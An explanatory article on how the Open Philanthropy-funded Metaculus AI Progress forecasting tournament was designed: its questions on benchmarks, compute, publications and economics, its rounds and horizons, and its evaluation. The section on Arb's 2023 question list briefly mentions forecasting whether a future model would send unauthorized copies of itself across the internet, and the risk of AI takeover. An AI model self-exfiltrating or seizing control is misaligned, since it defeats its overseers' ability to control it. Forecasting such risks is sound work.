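# How the Open Philanthropy-funded Metaculus AI Progress Tournament (2020–2023) was designed

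## What the tournament was and who commissioned it

Forecasting AI Progress was a public tournament to predict how artificial intelligence would develop. Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts from the public, opened it in December 2020 with $50,000 in prizes. Entrants predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare them. They also predicted figures for computing power, counts of research papers and some economic statistics. The target dates ranged from about six months to more than six years away. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned the forecasts as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI.

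### How a forecasting site works

On a forecasting site, staff write questions precise enough to have one answer, and many people submit numerical forecasts that show how unsure they are. The site combines these forecasts into one and scores each forecaster once the answer is known. In *AI Progress Essay Contest*, Metaculus staff compare the combining to taking an average, though the actual procedure is more elaborate and can give more weight to people with better past scores.

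For example, in Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet be* (2020), a question from the tournament's opening week, forecasters had to predict the best "top-1 accuracy" that anyone would have reported by 14 June 2021. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs on which researchers test image recognition, and top-1 accuracy is the percentage of test pictures for which a system's first guess at the label is right. The question opened on 14 December 2020 and closed to new forecasts on 13 February 2021, four months before the target date.

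Each forecaster submitted a probability distribution, a curve that spreads 100% probability over the possible results. Someone who expected no new record would draw a narrow spike just above the current one, while someone who thought a breakthrough likely would stretch the curve to the right. Curves could extend up to 95% accuracy, and forecasters could assign some probability to anything higher.

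Seventy-four people made forecasts. Metaculus reports that the median of the community prediction, a simple combination of their forecasts, was 86.57%. The community gave a 25% chance to a score below 86.46%, a 25% chance to one above 87.05%, and a 0.3% chance to one above 95%. The distribution extended further above the median than below it, as one would expect for a record, which can't fall. The actual result was 86.78%, within the middle half of the distribution.

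Metaculus also combines forecasts into the Metaculus prediction, which gives more weight to forecasters with good records. On this question its range was narrower, with a median of 86.53 and quartiles at 86.46 and 86.64, and the result was above the upper quartile. One question can't establish which method is better in general, but this one shows that the two can differ enough to matter when scores move by tenths of a point.

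Combining forecasts can improve accuracy because each person knows only part of what is relevant, so the combined forecast draws on more information than any one person has. Individual errors in opposite directions also cancel, but Metaculus says this works only if the group as a whole does not lean one way. That condition is hard to meet for AI, where most forecasters read the same papers and look at the same tables of results. If they share a mistaken view of the pace of progress, averaging their forecasts will produce a confident forecast with the same mistake.

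### From the contract to the evaluation

The project began with a $100,000 contract in July 2019. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of what Open Philanthropy recommends, states in its notice *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament* that the money was for "work related to forecasting the future of machine learning." Carl Shulman recommended the contract as an external investigator, a role for people who were not full-time staff. External investigators could not recommend organizations they were affiliated with, and their proposals went through the grantmaker's usual internal discussion. Open Philanthropy did not normally publish notices of contractor agreements but made an exception for this one. The notice gives no breakdown of the sum, so it is unclear whether it covered the $50,000 in prizes.

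Before the tournament, in late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus ran a series of AI questions on a subdomain that users knew as Metaculus AI, rather than on its main site. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an evaluation that Open Philanthropy later published, Prieto (2023) counts 34 resolved questions from this series, meaning questions with a recorded true answer. Of these, 23 were yes-or-no questions and 11 asked for a number. The forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts.

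According to Parallel, Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber of the company worked with Metaculus AI's users to write a dictionary of technical terms for AI forecasting, with funding from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity. Participation was low. The subdomain ended up with about 90 questions, and a typical one had 12 predictions a quarter of the way through its life, compared with 39 for AI questions on the main site. An open contest with prizes would be an obvious way to increase participation, though that may not have been the motive.

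The tournament opened in the second week of December 2020. Metaculus gives the date as 9 December on the tournament's home page, *Forecasting AI Progress*, but as 14 December in its rules for entrants. The ImageNet question also opened on 14 December. Forecasting ran in three overlapping rounds, and the last closed in mid-April 2021.

The end date is harder to pin down because a forecasting tournament ends in stages. Entrants stop forecasting, then the answers come in, then the organizers pay the winners. The overall leaderboard closed on 16 April 2021, which matches the close of forecasting. The rules anticipated an end around June 2021, which matches the arrival of the first answers. The home page now shows 1 May 2023, by which time the last of the two-year questions, which concerned February 2023, had come due.

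Metaculus launched the tournament as a proof of concept for putting probabilities on important questions about AI. It wanted to gather a "massive dataset" of forecasts over many time-frames, use that to train better methods of combining forecasts, and from the combined forecasts build "a highly accurate map of the future of AI." It also promised to make the results public. For advice it recruited a board of six:

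- Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Carroll Wainwright of OpenAI (Wainwright was also a co-founder of Metaculus)
- Owain Evans of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute
- Joscha Bach of the AI Foundation
- Saurabh Mishra, who managed Stanford's AI Index, a yearly compilation of much the same kind of statistics that the tournament used

These aims require different kinds of questions, because a proof of concept needs forecasts that can be checked soon and a map of the future needs forecasts about distant years. Metaculus put both kinds into every round. According to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), entrants had to answer the long-range questions to qualify for prizes, although their answers could not affect their ranking. The organizers wanted the same people to forecast at many time horizons so that they could measure how accuracy changes with the horizon.

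The tournament turned out smaller than "massive" suggests. Prieto reports between 25 and 100 forecasters per question in the data he analyzed. By June 2023, 69 questions had known answers, which are needed to train a method for weighting forecasters. That is enough to check whether forecasters generally expected too much or too little progress, but rather few for training a new way of combining forecasts.

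An essay competition followed in 2022, with submissions open from 8 February to 16 April. Metaculus named its prize after Hubert Dreyfus, the American philosopher known for criticizing the claims of early AI research, and asked writers to draw the tournament's separate forecasts together into a coherent view of AI's future. It reasoned that a decision-maker cannot learn from a probability alone what drives it or what to do about it. Metaculus received more than 20 entries and announced five winning essays by four authors. One winner, writing as AABoyles, asked whether recent progress had surprised the Metaculus community, and found that systems that played StarCraft or wrote code had arrived sooner than forecasters expected, while progress in protein folding and poker had not surprised them.

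Open Philanthropy published its evaluation of the tournament on 27 July 2023. Javier Prieto, who had begun it that April, wrote that the conclusions were his own and that nobody else had vetted them thoroughly. Three earlier analyses had examined Metaculus' record on AI questions. Prieto added a fourth because these questions came from a contest with money at stake, which should have made people forecast more carefully, and because they allowed him to test for systematic optimism or pessimism about AI progress.

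### The parallel run on Hypermind

Open Philanthropy paid Hypermind as well as Metaculus, recommending a contract of $121,124 for Hypermind to collaborate with Metaculus on the tournament. Luke Muehlhauser was the grant investigator. Hypermind, a French and American company founded in 2000, runs prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes and the odds serve as the group's forecast. It also keeps a panel of several hundred proven forecasters and has taken part in forecasting research for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* is dated March 2021, when the competition was already under way.

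The Hypermind competition ran from 16 February to 9 April 2021. *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023*, a report by the French AI news site ActuIA, describes 26 questions on hardware, research trends, benchmarks and economic impact, with a prize pot of almost €6,000 (about $7,000). The Hypermind contract was larger than the Metaculus one, but its prizes were about a seventh of the size. The target years were 2023 and 2030. The last Metaculus round also looked two years ahead and scored 26 questions, so the two lists may well have been the same, though the matching number is only suggestive.

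In ActuIA's *Forecasting the evolution of artificial intelligence*, Hypermind's co-founder Emile Servan-Schreiber said the contest would test whether a crowd could make credible medium- and long-term forecasts about AI. He appealed to a result that he called Scott Page's diversity theorem. Suppose several people estimate a quantity whose true value is θ, person i says sᵢ, and c is the average of their estimates. Then:

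(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average of its members' squared errors minus the variance of their estimates. If two people guess 86 and 88 and the truth is 86.5, their squared errors are 0.25 and 2.25, which average 1.25. The variance of their guesses around the mean of 87 is 1, so the crowd's squared error is 1.25 minus 1, or 0.25.

The formula guarantees that the average does at least as well as the crowd's typical member, but not that it beats the best member. Here it only ties with the person who said 86. Servan-Schreiber went on to argue that the more experts diverge on a complex subject, the more likely their combined opinion is to be the most reliable. Disagreement does increase the crowd's advantage over its typical member, but the crowd may still be inaccurate, since experts may disagree widely because they are all far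 off.

Metaculus and Hypermind ran the same questions, so a gap in accuracy between them could have shown how much the crowd or the method of combining forecasts matters. The Metaculus rules helped keep the crowds separate by barring entrants from answering the same questions on other platforms, and named Hypermind as an example. Servan-Schreiber promised results by mid-April 2021, but Hypermind appears never to have published them. Prieto's evaluation covers only the Metaculus forecasts, so the comparison is missing from the public record. Hypermind's better-known forecasts for MATH and MMLU, two benchmarks for language models, belong to a separate project.

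### How many questions there were

Published question counts for the Metaculus tournament range from 75 to 116, depending on what is counted. The plan was for about 30 prize questions in each of the three rounds. Metaculus' *Contests*, which preserves the original leaderboards, lists 29, 29 and 30 questions for the rounds, or 88 in total, but 81 for the overall ranking. Even the leading entrants in that ranking have scores on no more than 75. The round leaderboards also fall short of the listed numbers, with nobody credited with more than 24 questions in the second round or 26 in the third, which leaves 25 of the 75 for the first.

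Metaculus retired its contest pages in April 2021, just as forecasting ended, and the newer project pages do not match them. The project page for the first round of *Forecasting AI Progress* lists 51 questions and gives start and end dates in April 2020, months before the launch. Metaculus lists 34 questions for the second round and 31 for the third, for a total of 116. Prieto counted 111 questions, of which 69 had been resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

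| Round | Contest leaderboard | Most scored for one entrant | Project page | Resolved by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Likelihood | 29 | 25 | 51 | 24 |
| Hill Climbing | 29 | 24 | 34 | 22 |
| Deep Learning | 30 | 26 | 31 | 23 |
| Whole tournament | 81 | 75 | 116 | 69 |

The last column sorts Prieto's 69 questions by the date they were about, and its counts are close to the number of scored questions in every round. The two sets are probably the same, apart from a few questions whose answers were ambiguous. If so, most of the other 42 questions in Prieto's total are the long-range ones that entrants had to answer but were not scored on.

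The smaller gaps are harder to explain. Metaculus reserved the right to drop ambiguous questions, which may account for the fall from 88 to 81. Some pages also covered the same quantity on several dates. For instance, forecasters predicted the combined performance of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers for June 2021, November 2021 and November 2022, which can be counted as one question or three. For most purposes, 111 is the best count of the questions people forecast, and 75 is the best count of those that determined the prizes.

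## Choosing what to ask about

Prieto sorts the tournament's questions into four kinds: benchmarks, computing power, publications and economic indicators. In the spreadsheet behind the evaluation, nearly half of the 69 questions with a clear answer by June 2023 concern benchmarks. Because Metaculus asked about most indicators at more than one date, the 69 questions cover only 30 indicators.

| Category | Resolved questions | Different indicators | Subjects |
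|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 13 | Images (19 questions), language (11), a video game (2) |
| Publications | 17 | 6 | Papers posted online in six research fields |
| Compute | 10 | 5 | Supercomputers (6), the largest training run (2), graphics chips (2) |
| Economy | 10 | 6 | Stock market (5), software's share of US GDP (3), chip production (1), automation of jobs (1) |

### Benchmarks

Most benchmark questions, like the ImageNet question, asked for the record on a given date. One was about COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined and labeled the objects. A system has to draw a box around each object and name it. Its score, box average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and increases when the system finds more of the objects, raises fewer false alarms and places its boxes more exactly. In Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art object detection performance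 on COCO be* (2020), 35 people predicted the record for June 2021, which turned out to be 58.7. By February 2023 it was 65.4.

SuperGLUE combines several tests of language understanding, such as answering questions about a passage, into one score out of 100. Metaculus' SuperGLUE question (2020) asked for the record score in mid-June 2021, which turned out to be 90.4. The benchmark's creators had put human performance at 89.8, so SuperGLUE had little left to measure. That may be why only one of the 69 questions used it.

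WikiText-103, a body of text from Wikipedia, tests how well a language model predicts each word from the words before it. The score is the model's perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in the test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th word. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of 1/15 would have a perplexity of 15, as if it were picking at random from 15 words. Lower is better, and the record fell from 15.79 in June 2021 to 14.80 in January 2022.

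Montezuma's Revenge is an old Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps. Systems that learn by trial and error find it hard because random play almost never earns points, so they get little feedback to learn from. Researchers can make it easier by building in facts about the game, such as which room the character is in. Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) counted only systems without this kind of help. Uber's *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* describes a method that raised the record about a hundredfold by returning to promising places and exploring from there. Go-Explore could run with or without built-in knowledge, so the restriction affected which scores were eligible.

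### Computing power

Six of the ten compute questions used the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest known supercomputers, ranked by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations. Forecasters predicted the speed of the fastest machine, the combined speed of all 500, and the United States' share of that total. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of the performance (in exaFLOPS)* lists the combined speed as 2.8 exaFLOPS in June 2021 and 3.04 that November, where one exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ calculations per second. By November 2022 it was 4.86.

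Two questions were about the most computation ever used to train a single AI system. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) also covers later dates, up to the end of 2030. A petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ calculations per second for 24 hours, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ calculations. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes an estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Growth was slower in the tournament's results, from 13,542 petaFLOPS-days by January 2022 to about 31,700 by February 2023, doubling every ten to eleven months.

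The last two compute questions were about graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which researchers train most AI systems. Prieto describes the indicator they covered as calculations per dollar, but Metaculus' *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)* used the G3D Mark, a 3D graphics score, divided by the price.

### Publications and the economy

For publications, forecasters predicted how many papers in a given field researchers would post on arXiv, an open online repository where most AI researchers share their work. The fields differ greatly in size. Between 14 December 2020 and 14 June 2021, there were 8,207 papers on computer vision, 3,938 on language and 744 on few-shot learning (learning a task from a handful of examples). Metaculus (2020) recorded 1,590 on reinforcement learning, a form of learning by trial and error. The answer to Metaculus' *How many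 e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* was 260. The smallest field was multi-modal learning, in which systems combine text, images or sound, with 109.

The economic questions had the loosest connection to AI. Forecasters predicted the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the price of IGM, a fund that holds shares in technology companies. They also predicted the combined weight of the information technology and communications sectors in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The remaining questions covered software and information services as a share of US GDP, the Federal Reserve's index of chip and circuit-board production, and a rating of how automated important American occupations were.

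### How Metaculus chose the questions

Open Philanthropy gives the clearest description of the intended subjects in its notice of the Hypermind contract, which lists four themes: hardware and supercomputing, performance and benchmarks, research trends, and economic and financial impact. These match Prieto's categories one for one. But Good Ventures dates the contract to March 2021, when Metaculus had already opened its last round, so the themes may describe an existing list and don't show that Open Philanthropy set the subjects in advance.

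The advisory board is the other documented influence. Metaculus published the advisers' names and affiliations but not their duties, so it is unclear whether they proposed questions, reviewed drafts or only lent their names. Four of the six worked at OpenAI or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and their research included responsible AI development and AI safety. If they had shaped the list heavily, one might expect more questions about safety. Only one of the 30 indicators concerns it, a count of papers on safety, interpretability and explainability.

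The list looks more like Stanford's AI Index, which the adviser Saurabh Mishra managed. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) also counts papers, with a separate count for deep learning, and includes economic measures. But these are more specific to AI than the tournament's. They include private investment in AI companies and an index of AI hiring, neither of which is among the 69 questions.

The organizers had to choose questions without a settled method, because researchers had not agreed on what to measure. In October 2019 the AI Index brought together more than 150 experts to discuss measurement, and *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes six central problems drawn from their presentations. *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (2020), a separate work that shares the tournament's name, appeared four months before the tournament opened. It lists which indicators are most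 useful as an open research question, and names computing power, talent, investment, economic impact and benchmark performance as candidates.

The organizers do not appear to have published an account of how they chose the questions. *Launching the Forecasting AI Progress Tournament*, the December 2020 announcement, promises forecasts on "key questions related to the future of AI" but gives no criteria for what makes a question key. Metaculus credits the questions on SuperGLUE and reinforcement learning to a collective account called MetaculusOutlooks, so the individuals who wrote them are unknown. Tamay Besiroglu, who helped organize the tournament, later published work using similar data, but it does not explain the selection.

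The rest is inference from the questions themselves. All 69 have numerical answers, whereas most of the resolved questions in Metaculus' earlier AI series were yes-or-no. A numerical forecast contains more information, because a distribution over ImageNet accuracy gives a probability for every threshold rather than only for one, such as 88%. The answers came mostly from data that outsiders could look up, such as leaderboards, the arXiv repository, share prices and government statistics. Because most of the indicators had a history, forecasters could start by extending a trend.

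These features suited the organizers' aim of building a large dataset better than they suited a funder worried about advanced AI. A list of familiar statistics leaves out whatever companies keep private, as well as unprecedented events such as the first serious accident caused by an AI system or the first system that can do most of a researcher's job.

### What the answers could tell a funder

One of Open Philanthropy's main interests was AI timelines, estimates of when AI might transform the economy and society. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, drafted a model of when developers could afford to train such a system. In simplified form, it becomes affordable in the first year t for which:

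S(t) × P(t) ≥ R(t)

S is how much money a developer would spend on one training run, P is the number of calculations a dollar buys, and R is the number of calculations the training requires with the methods of the time. Suppose R stays fixed at about 1,000 times what developers can now afford, which is about ten doublings away. If S and P each double every two years, their product doubles every year and reaches R in ten years. If P doubles only every four years, reaching R takes more than 13 years. Small changes in an expected trend can therefore considerably change the date when the product reaches R.

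The largest training run corresponds to the left side of the inequality, so it was probably the most useful indicator for this purpose. GPU price-performance should have been a good measure of P, but the graphics score made it a poor one. It fell from 40.8 points per dollar in June 2021 to 23.2 in January 2022, and later rose to 80.1. The fall came from a jump in prices, probably caused by disrupted supply chains and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Developers of large AI systems mostly buy or rent data-center chips on different terms, so this swing was a poor guide to their costs.

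Prieto objects to the TOP500 questions because most of the listed machines seem to run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest have no GPUs. Fugaku, the Japanese machine that led the list in 2020 and 2021, had none. The tournament's results support the objection. Between November 2021 and November 2022, the combined speed of the list grew by 1.82 exaFLOPS. Frontier, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, contributed 1.10 of that, or about 60%. This single government purchase also increased the American share of the total.

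Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, add that owners submit machines to the TOP500 voluntarily, which leaves too little data to measure trends in AI computing reliably. They estimate from their own dataset that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold per year between 2019 and 2025. The TOP500 total grew about 1.5-fold per year between June 2021 and November 2022. The first figure covers only the leading systems and the second covers the whole list, but the gap is large, and anyone who used the TOP500 as a stand-in for AI computing would have underestimated its growth.

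The choice was still reasonable in 2020, although a public list of mostly public machines was an imperfect source. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading AI supercomputer in January 2019 was Summit, a government machine at Oak Ridge with 27,648 AI chips, and they used TOP500 entries with many GPUs as one of their main sources. Companies owned only about 40% of the AI computing power in their dataset in 2019. By 2025 the companies' share had risen to 80%, so the indicator became less relevant over the period that the long-range questions were meant to cover.

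Of the four categories, only benchmarks measure what AI systems can do. But a good score matters to a funder only if it accompanies a larger development. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, proposed a demanding test for indicators. If E is the important development and Y is the event that the indicator reaches its target, a good indicator has P(Y | E) ≈ 1 and P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1, so it almost always reaches the target when the development happens and almost never does otherwise. Several of the benchmarks failed the first half of this test in a surprising way.

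| Benchmark | June 2021 | January 2022 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (box average precision) | 58.70 | 63.30 | 65.40 |
| SQuAD2.0 (% exact match) | 90.94 | 90.94 | 90.94 |
| WikiSQL (% accuracy) | 87.80 | no result | 87.80 |
| WikiText-103 (perplexity) | 15.79 | 14.80 | 14.80 |
| One Billion Word (perplexity) | no result | 20.25 | 20.25 |
| Montezuma's Revenge (points) | no result | 43,791 | 43,791 |

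SQuAD2.0 tests whether a system can answer questions about a passage, WikiSQL tests whether it can turn a question into a database query, and One Billion Word tests whether it can predict the next word. For all four language benchmarks with a February 2023 result, that result was the same as the previous one. A funder who had only these results would have concluded that language research had stalled, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and language was the area in which AI was advancing most visibly.

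The February 2023 questions on WikiText-103 and One Billion Word excluded models trained on extra data. Developers had built the best language models by training them on huge amounts of additional text, so the restriction removed most of the relevant progress. For SQuAD2.0 and WikiSQL, the likelier explanation is that researchers had moved on to harder tests and few were still trying to set a record. Some of this was foreseeable. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge from law to medicine, had been available since September 2020, and OpenAI had shown with GPT-3 earlier that year how much a language model could gain from more data and computing power. Even so, the organizers devoted 19 of the 32 resolved benchmark questions to images.

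Prieto also objects that the number of papers over about six months may depend more on conference schedules than on a field's growth. Researchers do rush to post papers around conference deadlines, but the effect seems to have been small here. Metaculus had counts for five fields, both for the half-year to mid-June 2021 and for the year from mid-January 2021 to mid-January 2022. In every field, the half-year total was between 45% and 49% of the full-year total. For a field growing steadily by 15% a year, it would be about 48%. One half-year is limited evidence, though, and conference schedules could matter more over shorter periods.

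Metaculus also counted papers over the two years to February 2023, and subtracting the one-year figure gives a rough estimate of output in the second year. It was 13% to 16% higher than in the first year for vision, language, reinforcement learning and safety, but 45% higher for few-shot learning. GPT-3 had drawn attention to this ability to learn a task from a few examples in its instructions. Part of the rise may reflect researchers using a fashionable label more often, but the paper counts were still a better clue to the direction of research than the language benchmarks, where records such as the one on SQuAD2.0 had not changed.

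The best case for publications and compute treats them as inputs to research. This is how Besiroglu used such data afterwards in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), which Besiroglu co-wrote. The study uses machine-learning papers to estimate researchers' skills, and data on the computing power behind work on two computer-vision tasks. From these it estimates how labor and capital combine to produce new ideas. In the simplest version of such a model:

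new ideas = c × Kᵅ × Lᵝ

K is capital, which for AI research includes computing equipment, L is researchers' skilled labor, and c is a constant. If α is 0.3, then 10% more capital produces about 3% more ideas. The study found that deep learning depends notably more on capital than American science and engineering do in general. If that is right, AI could keep advancing quickly as long as spending on computers grows, even if the number of researchers doesn't. This possibility matters more to a funder estimating timelines than any single benchmark score.

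Seen this way, the tournament's list of questions makes more sense. Paper counts stand in for research effort, compute questions for capital, and benchmarks for results. The tournament had all three for computer vision, which would also make its emphasis on images easier to defend. But there is no evidence that the organizers built the list on this plan, and the forecasts were not well suited to it. Forecasters answered each question separately, so their answers do not show whether those who expected more computing power also expected higher scores. Conditional questions, such as what the COCO record would be if the largest training run grew tenfold, would have shown this directly.

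Economic indicators could in principle show whether AI was changing the world outside laboratories, but over two years its effect was too weak to distinguish from everything else that moves markets and national accounts. The price of IGM fell from about $393 in June 2021 to about $281 in February 2023, though the second figure is in 2019 dollars, which exaggerates the drop. Software and information services made up 3.09% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2021 and 3.13% in the third quarter of 2022. AI would have visibly changed these figures only after it had transformed the economy, when a funder would hardly need a forecasting tournament to detect the change. The Federal Reserve's chip-production index was more closely related to AI, but it covered all kinds of electronics.

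*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), from the AI Index, still uses indicators like these, including counts of papers and supercomputers and the measured speed of those machines. It compares countries, so a rough measure of research capacity is reasonable. Having many supercomputers is evidence that a country can do AI research, but much weaker evidence of when AI will reach a particular level.

### The 2023 long list

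Open Philanthropy later commissioned a list of questions drawn up in a different way. *AI safety forecasting questions*, which the consultancy Arb Research prepared in 2023, begins from what a funder would want to know and only then considers whether anyone could find out the answer. Each question has one to three stars for importance. The three-star questions also carry labels for the kind of work they call for:

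- forecasting tournaments
- rough numerical estimates
- longer research projects
- data gathering
- forecasts by a specialist group, where a question might never have a clear answer

The ratings can serve as a rough check on the tournament's choices. Two of its compute indicators have close equivalents with three stars and the tournament label: the size of the largest training run, and the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys on NVIDIA's most advanced chip. The number of machine-learning papers on arXiv gets two stars. The date when a model will achieve a perfect score on MMLU gets one, as does the future valuation of OpenAI or Anthropic. The ratings are only the compilers' judgment, but they suggest that most of the tournament's questions covered indicators of middling value, and only ten covered the category that a timelines model needs most. Oddly, 12 of the list's 14 questions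 that ask directly for inputs to Cotra's model get a single star.

It covers a much wider range of topics than the tournament did, with sections on safety and alignment, regulation, military uses, public opinion and the effects of deliberately slowing AI down. One three-star question is how likely it is that the first model trained with at least ten times GPT-4's computing power would send unauthorized copies of itself across the internet. Another is how long it would take to go from automating 15% of labor to 60%.

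These questions matter more than the record on WikiSQL, but nobody can settle them by looking up a number. Arb proposed a resolution council, a panel that would give its best estimate where no source existed. It could estimate, for example, what share of working hours people spend overseeing AI systems. But forecasters would then have to predict the panel's judgment as well as the facts, and the panel might take years to produce an answer that many people disputed. Another question is how much risk of human extinction or permanent AI takeover would come from the first training run at least ten times the size of GPT-4's. The compilers thought a council would partly defeat the point there, since it would not necessarily know more than the forecasters. They also admitted that the line between questions fit for a tournament and questions too hard to resolve was fairly arbitrary.

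Arb credited the Metaculus tournament with "bounded success" and suggested that Open Philanthropy try Manifold, a prediction market with looser standards for questions, if it could use only one platform. Metaculus nevertheless took most of the questions for *Future of AI* (2024), a series that opened in January 2024, from Arb's list. The series credits Gavin Leech, Nuño Sempere, David Mathers and Misha Yagudin with identifying them. Its subjects include companies' safety teams and the European Union's AI Act, neither of which was among the tournament's 30 indicators.

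Organizers can also choose questions to test a particular theory of how AI will develop. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes an AI Digest survey that tracks something like the view that automating AI research will lead to a surge in capabilities. About half of its questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research, and the other half concerned real-world effects. Organizers can use a theory to work out which indicators should move first, and so which results would count against it. But someone who rejects the theory may learn little from the answers, whereas the tournament's statistics did not depend on any single view of the future.

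## Setting the horizons and the three rounds

The tournament's three rounds opened about a month apart, each with a longer forecasting horizon than the last. Forecasters had roughly two months for each round. The dates on Metaculus' contest pages and individual questions sometimes differ by a few days, and the table gives the range where they do.

| Round | Horizon | Opened | Closed to forecasts | Target date | Listed questions |
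|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Likelihood | 6 months | 9–14 December 2020 | 13–14 February 2021 | 14 June 2021 | 29 |
| Hill Climbing | 12 months | 13 January 2021 | 13–15 March 2021 | 14 January 2022 | 29 |
| Deep Learning | 24 months | 13–14 February 2021 | 14–16 April 2021 | 14 February 2023 | 30 |

The round names come from machine learning and have no evident connection to the horizons. Maximum likelihood means fitting a model by choosing the settings that make the observed data most probable. Hill climbing means searching by repeatedly taking small steps that improve the result. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, means training neural networks with many layers.

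Most questions in a round used the same target date, but some data come out only at fixed times. For example, the TOP500 list appears in June and November, so the Hill Climbing Round used the November 2021 list, two months before the round's usual target date.

The horizons in the table are measured from the opening of a round. Forecasters could revise their answers until the close, when the target dates were only about 4, 10 and 22 months away. These shorter horizons matter for the evaluation because Prieto used the forecasts as they stood at closing.

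Prieto also measured each horizon up to the day Metaculus recorded the answer, which could be much later than the date the question was about. For the question about the COCO record as of 14 January 2022, Metaculus recorded the answer on 22 March, which added 67 days to a true horizon of 307. Several questions about June 2021 have horizons of 281 days in Prieto's data, though the true figure was about 120, so they look almost as distant as the 12-month questions. Prieto found no strong evidence that accuracy fell with horizon, but these errors would make such a decline harder to detect.

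### One indicator, three dates

Asking about the same indicator in every round lets an analyst vary the horizon while keeping the subject fixed. A question about ImageNet in six months and one about a share price in two years differ in both subject and horizon, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of the horizon.

For example, Metaculus asked in December 2020 what the COCO record would be in June 2021, and repeated the question in the later rounds with new dates. The forecasts below are the Metaculus prediction when each question closed. The simpler community prediction was always within 0.7 points of this.

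| Target date | Forecasters | Median forecast | Middle half of the distribution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2021 | 35 | 57.4 | 57.3–57.6 | 58.7 |
| 14 January 2022 | 30 | 58.9 | 57.6–62.1 | 63.3 |
| 14 February 2023 | 31 | 63.5 | 60.9–66.2 | 65.4 |

The middle half of the distribution widened from 0.3 points to 4.5 and then 5.3, as it should for later, less certain dates. But all three results were above the median, and only the one for February 2023 was inside the middle half. On this indicator, forecasters were most overconfident about the nearest date, June 2021, for which their forecast was so narrow that a gain of 1.3 points was a large surprise.

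Forecasters seem to have expected progress to speed up, but it slowed down. The median forecast rose by 1.5 points between the June 2021 and January 2022 questions, and by 4.6 points between the January 2022 and February 2023 questions. The actual record rose by 4.6 points and then by 2.1 over the same periods.

That reading is too simple because Metaculus collected the three forecasts in different months. Prieto notes that a record-breaking paper appeared about a month after forecasting closed on the June 2021 question. Forecasters on the February 2023 question had until mid-April to see it, so part of the jump in the median was probably a reaction to news. Asking about all three dates at once, in December 2020, would have removed this problem, but entrants would have had about 90 questions to answer in the same two months.

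A fair comparison also requires the same forecasters, and the tournament did well on this. Of the 94 people on Metaculus's Hill Climbing leaderboard, 30 have scores on at least 23 of the round's 24 scored questions. On the Deep Learning leaderboard, 25 of those 30 have scores on at least 24 of the 26 scored questions. Many others answered only one or two questions, but these 25 formed a stable panel, probably partly because forecasters were required to answer every question.

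Metaculus did not repeat the questions perfectly. Two days after opening the COCO question for January 2022, it opened a near-copy that asked for "average precision" without specifying boxes. Researchers also use that measure for how well a system traces an object's outline. The near-copy's 25 forecasters gave a median of 56.1, about three points below the community's median on the other version. Metaculus later declared the near-copy's result ambiguous, which removed it from the contest under the rules.

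### When one shock hits every version

The main drawback of repeating an indicator is that one event can spoil several forecasts. For GPU price-performance, forecasters expected about 63 points per dollar in June 2021 and 69 in January 2022. Because GPU prices jumped, the first forecast was about 50% too high and the second was three times the actual figure. These count as two of the largest misses in the tournament, though both came from the same mistake.

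The paper counts had the same problem. Forecasters overestimated the number of papers on vision, language and reinforcement learning by 14% to 19% in the Hill Climbing Round and by 20% to 23% in the Deep Learning Round. Prieto suggests they expected earlier exponential growth to continue. The count for the year to January 2022 also shared 11 months with the two-year count to February 2023, so many of the same papers appeared in both answers.

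A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much information this costs:

effective number of questions ≈ n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the average number of questions per indicator, and ρ is the correlation between forecasting errors on the same indicator. The tournament had 69 resolved questions on 30 indicators, so m is 2.3. If ρ is 0.5, the 69 questions are equivalent to about 42 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 30. The true number may be even lower, because one shock can affect several indicators. For example, the fall in technology shares in 2022 hurt the forecasts for both Alphabet and the IGM fund.

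Forecasters also could not learn from their results between rounds, because the last round closed in mid-April 2021, two months before the first answers came due. Anyone who relied too heavily on exponential growth in December could repeat the error in February without finding out. A longer tournament could have asked about an indicator again after each result to test whether forecasters improve with feedback, but it would have had to keep its entrants for two years instead of four months.

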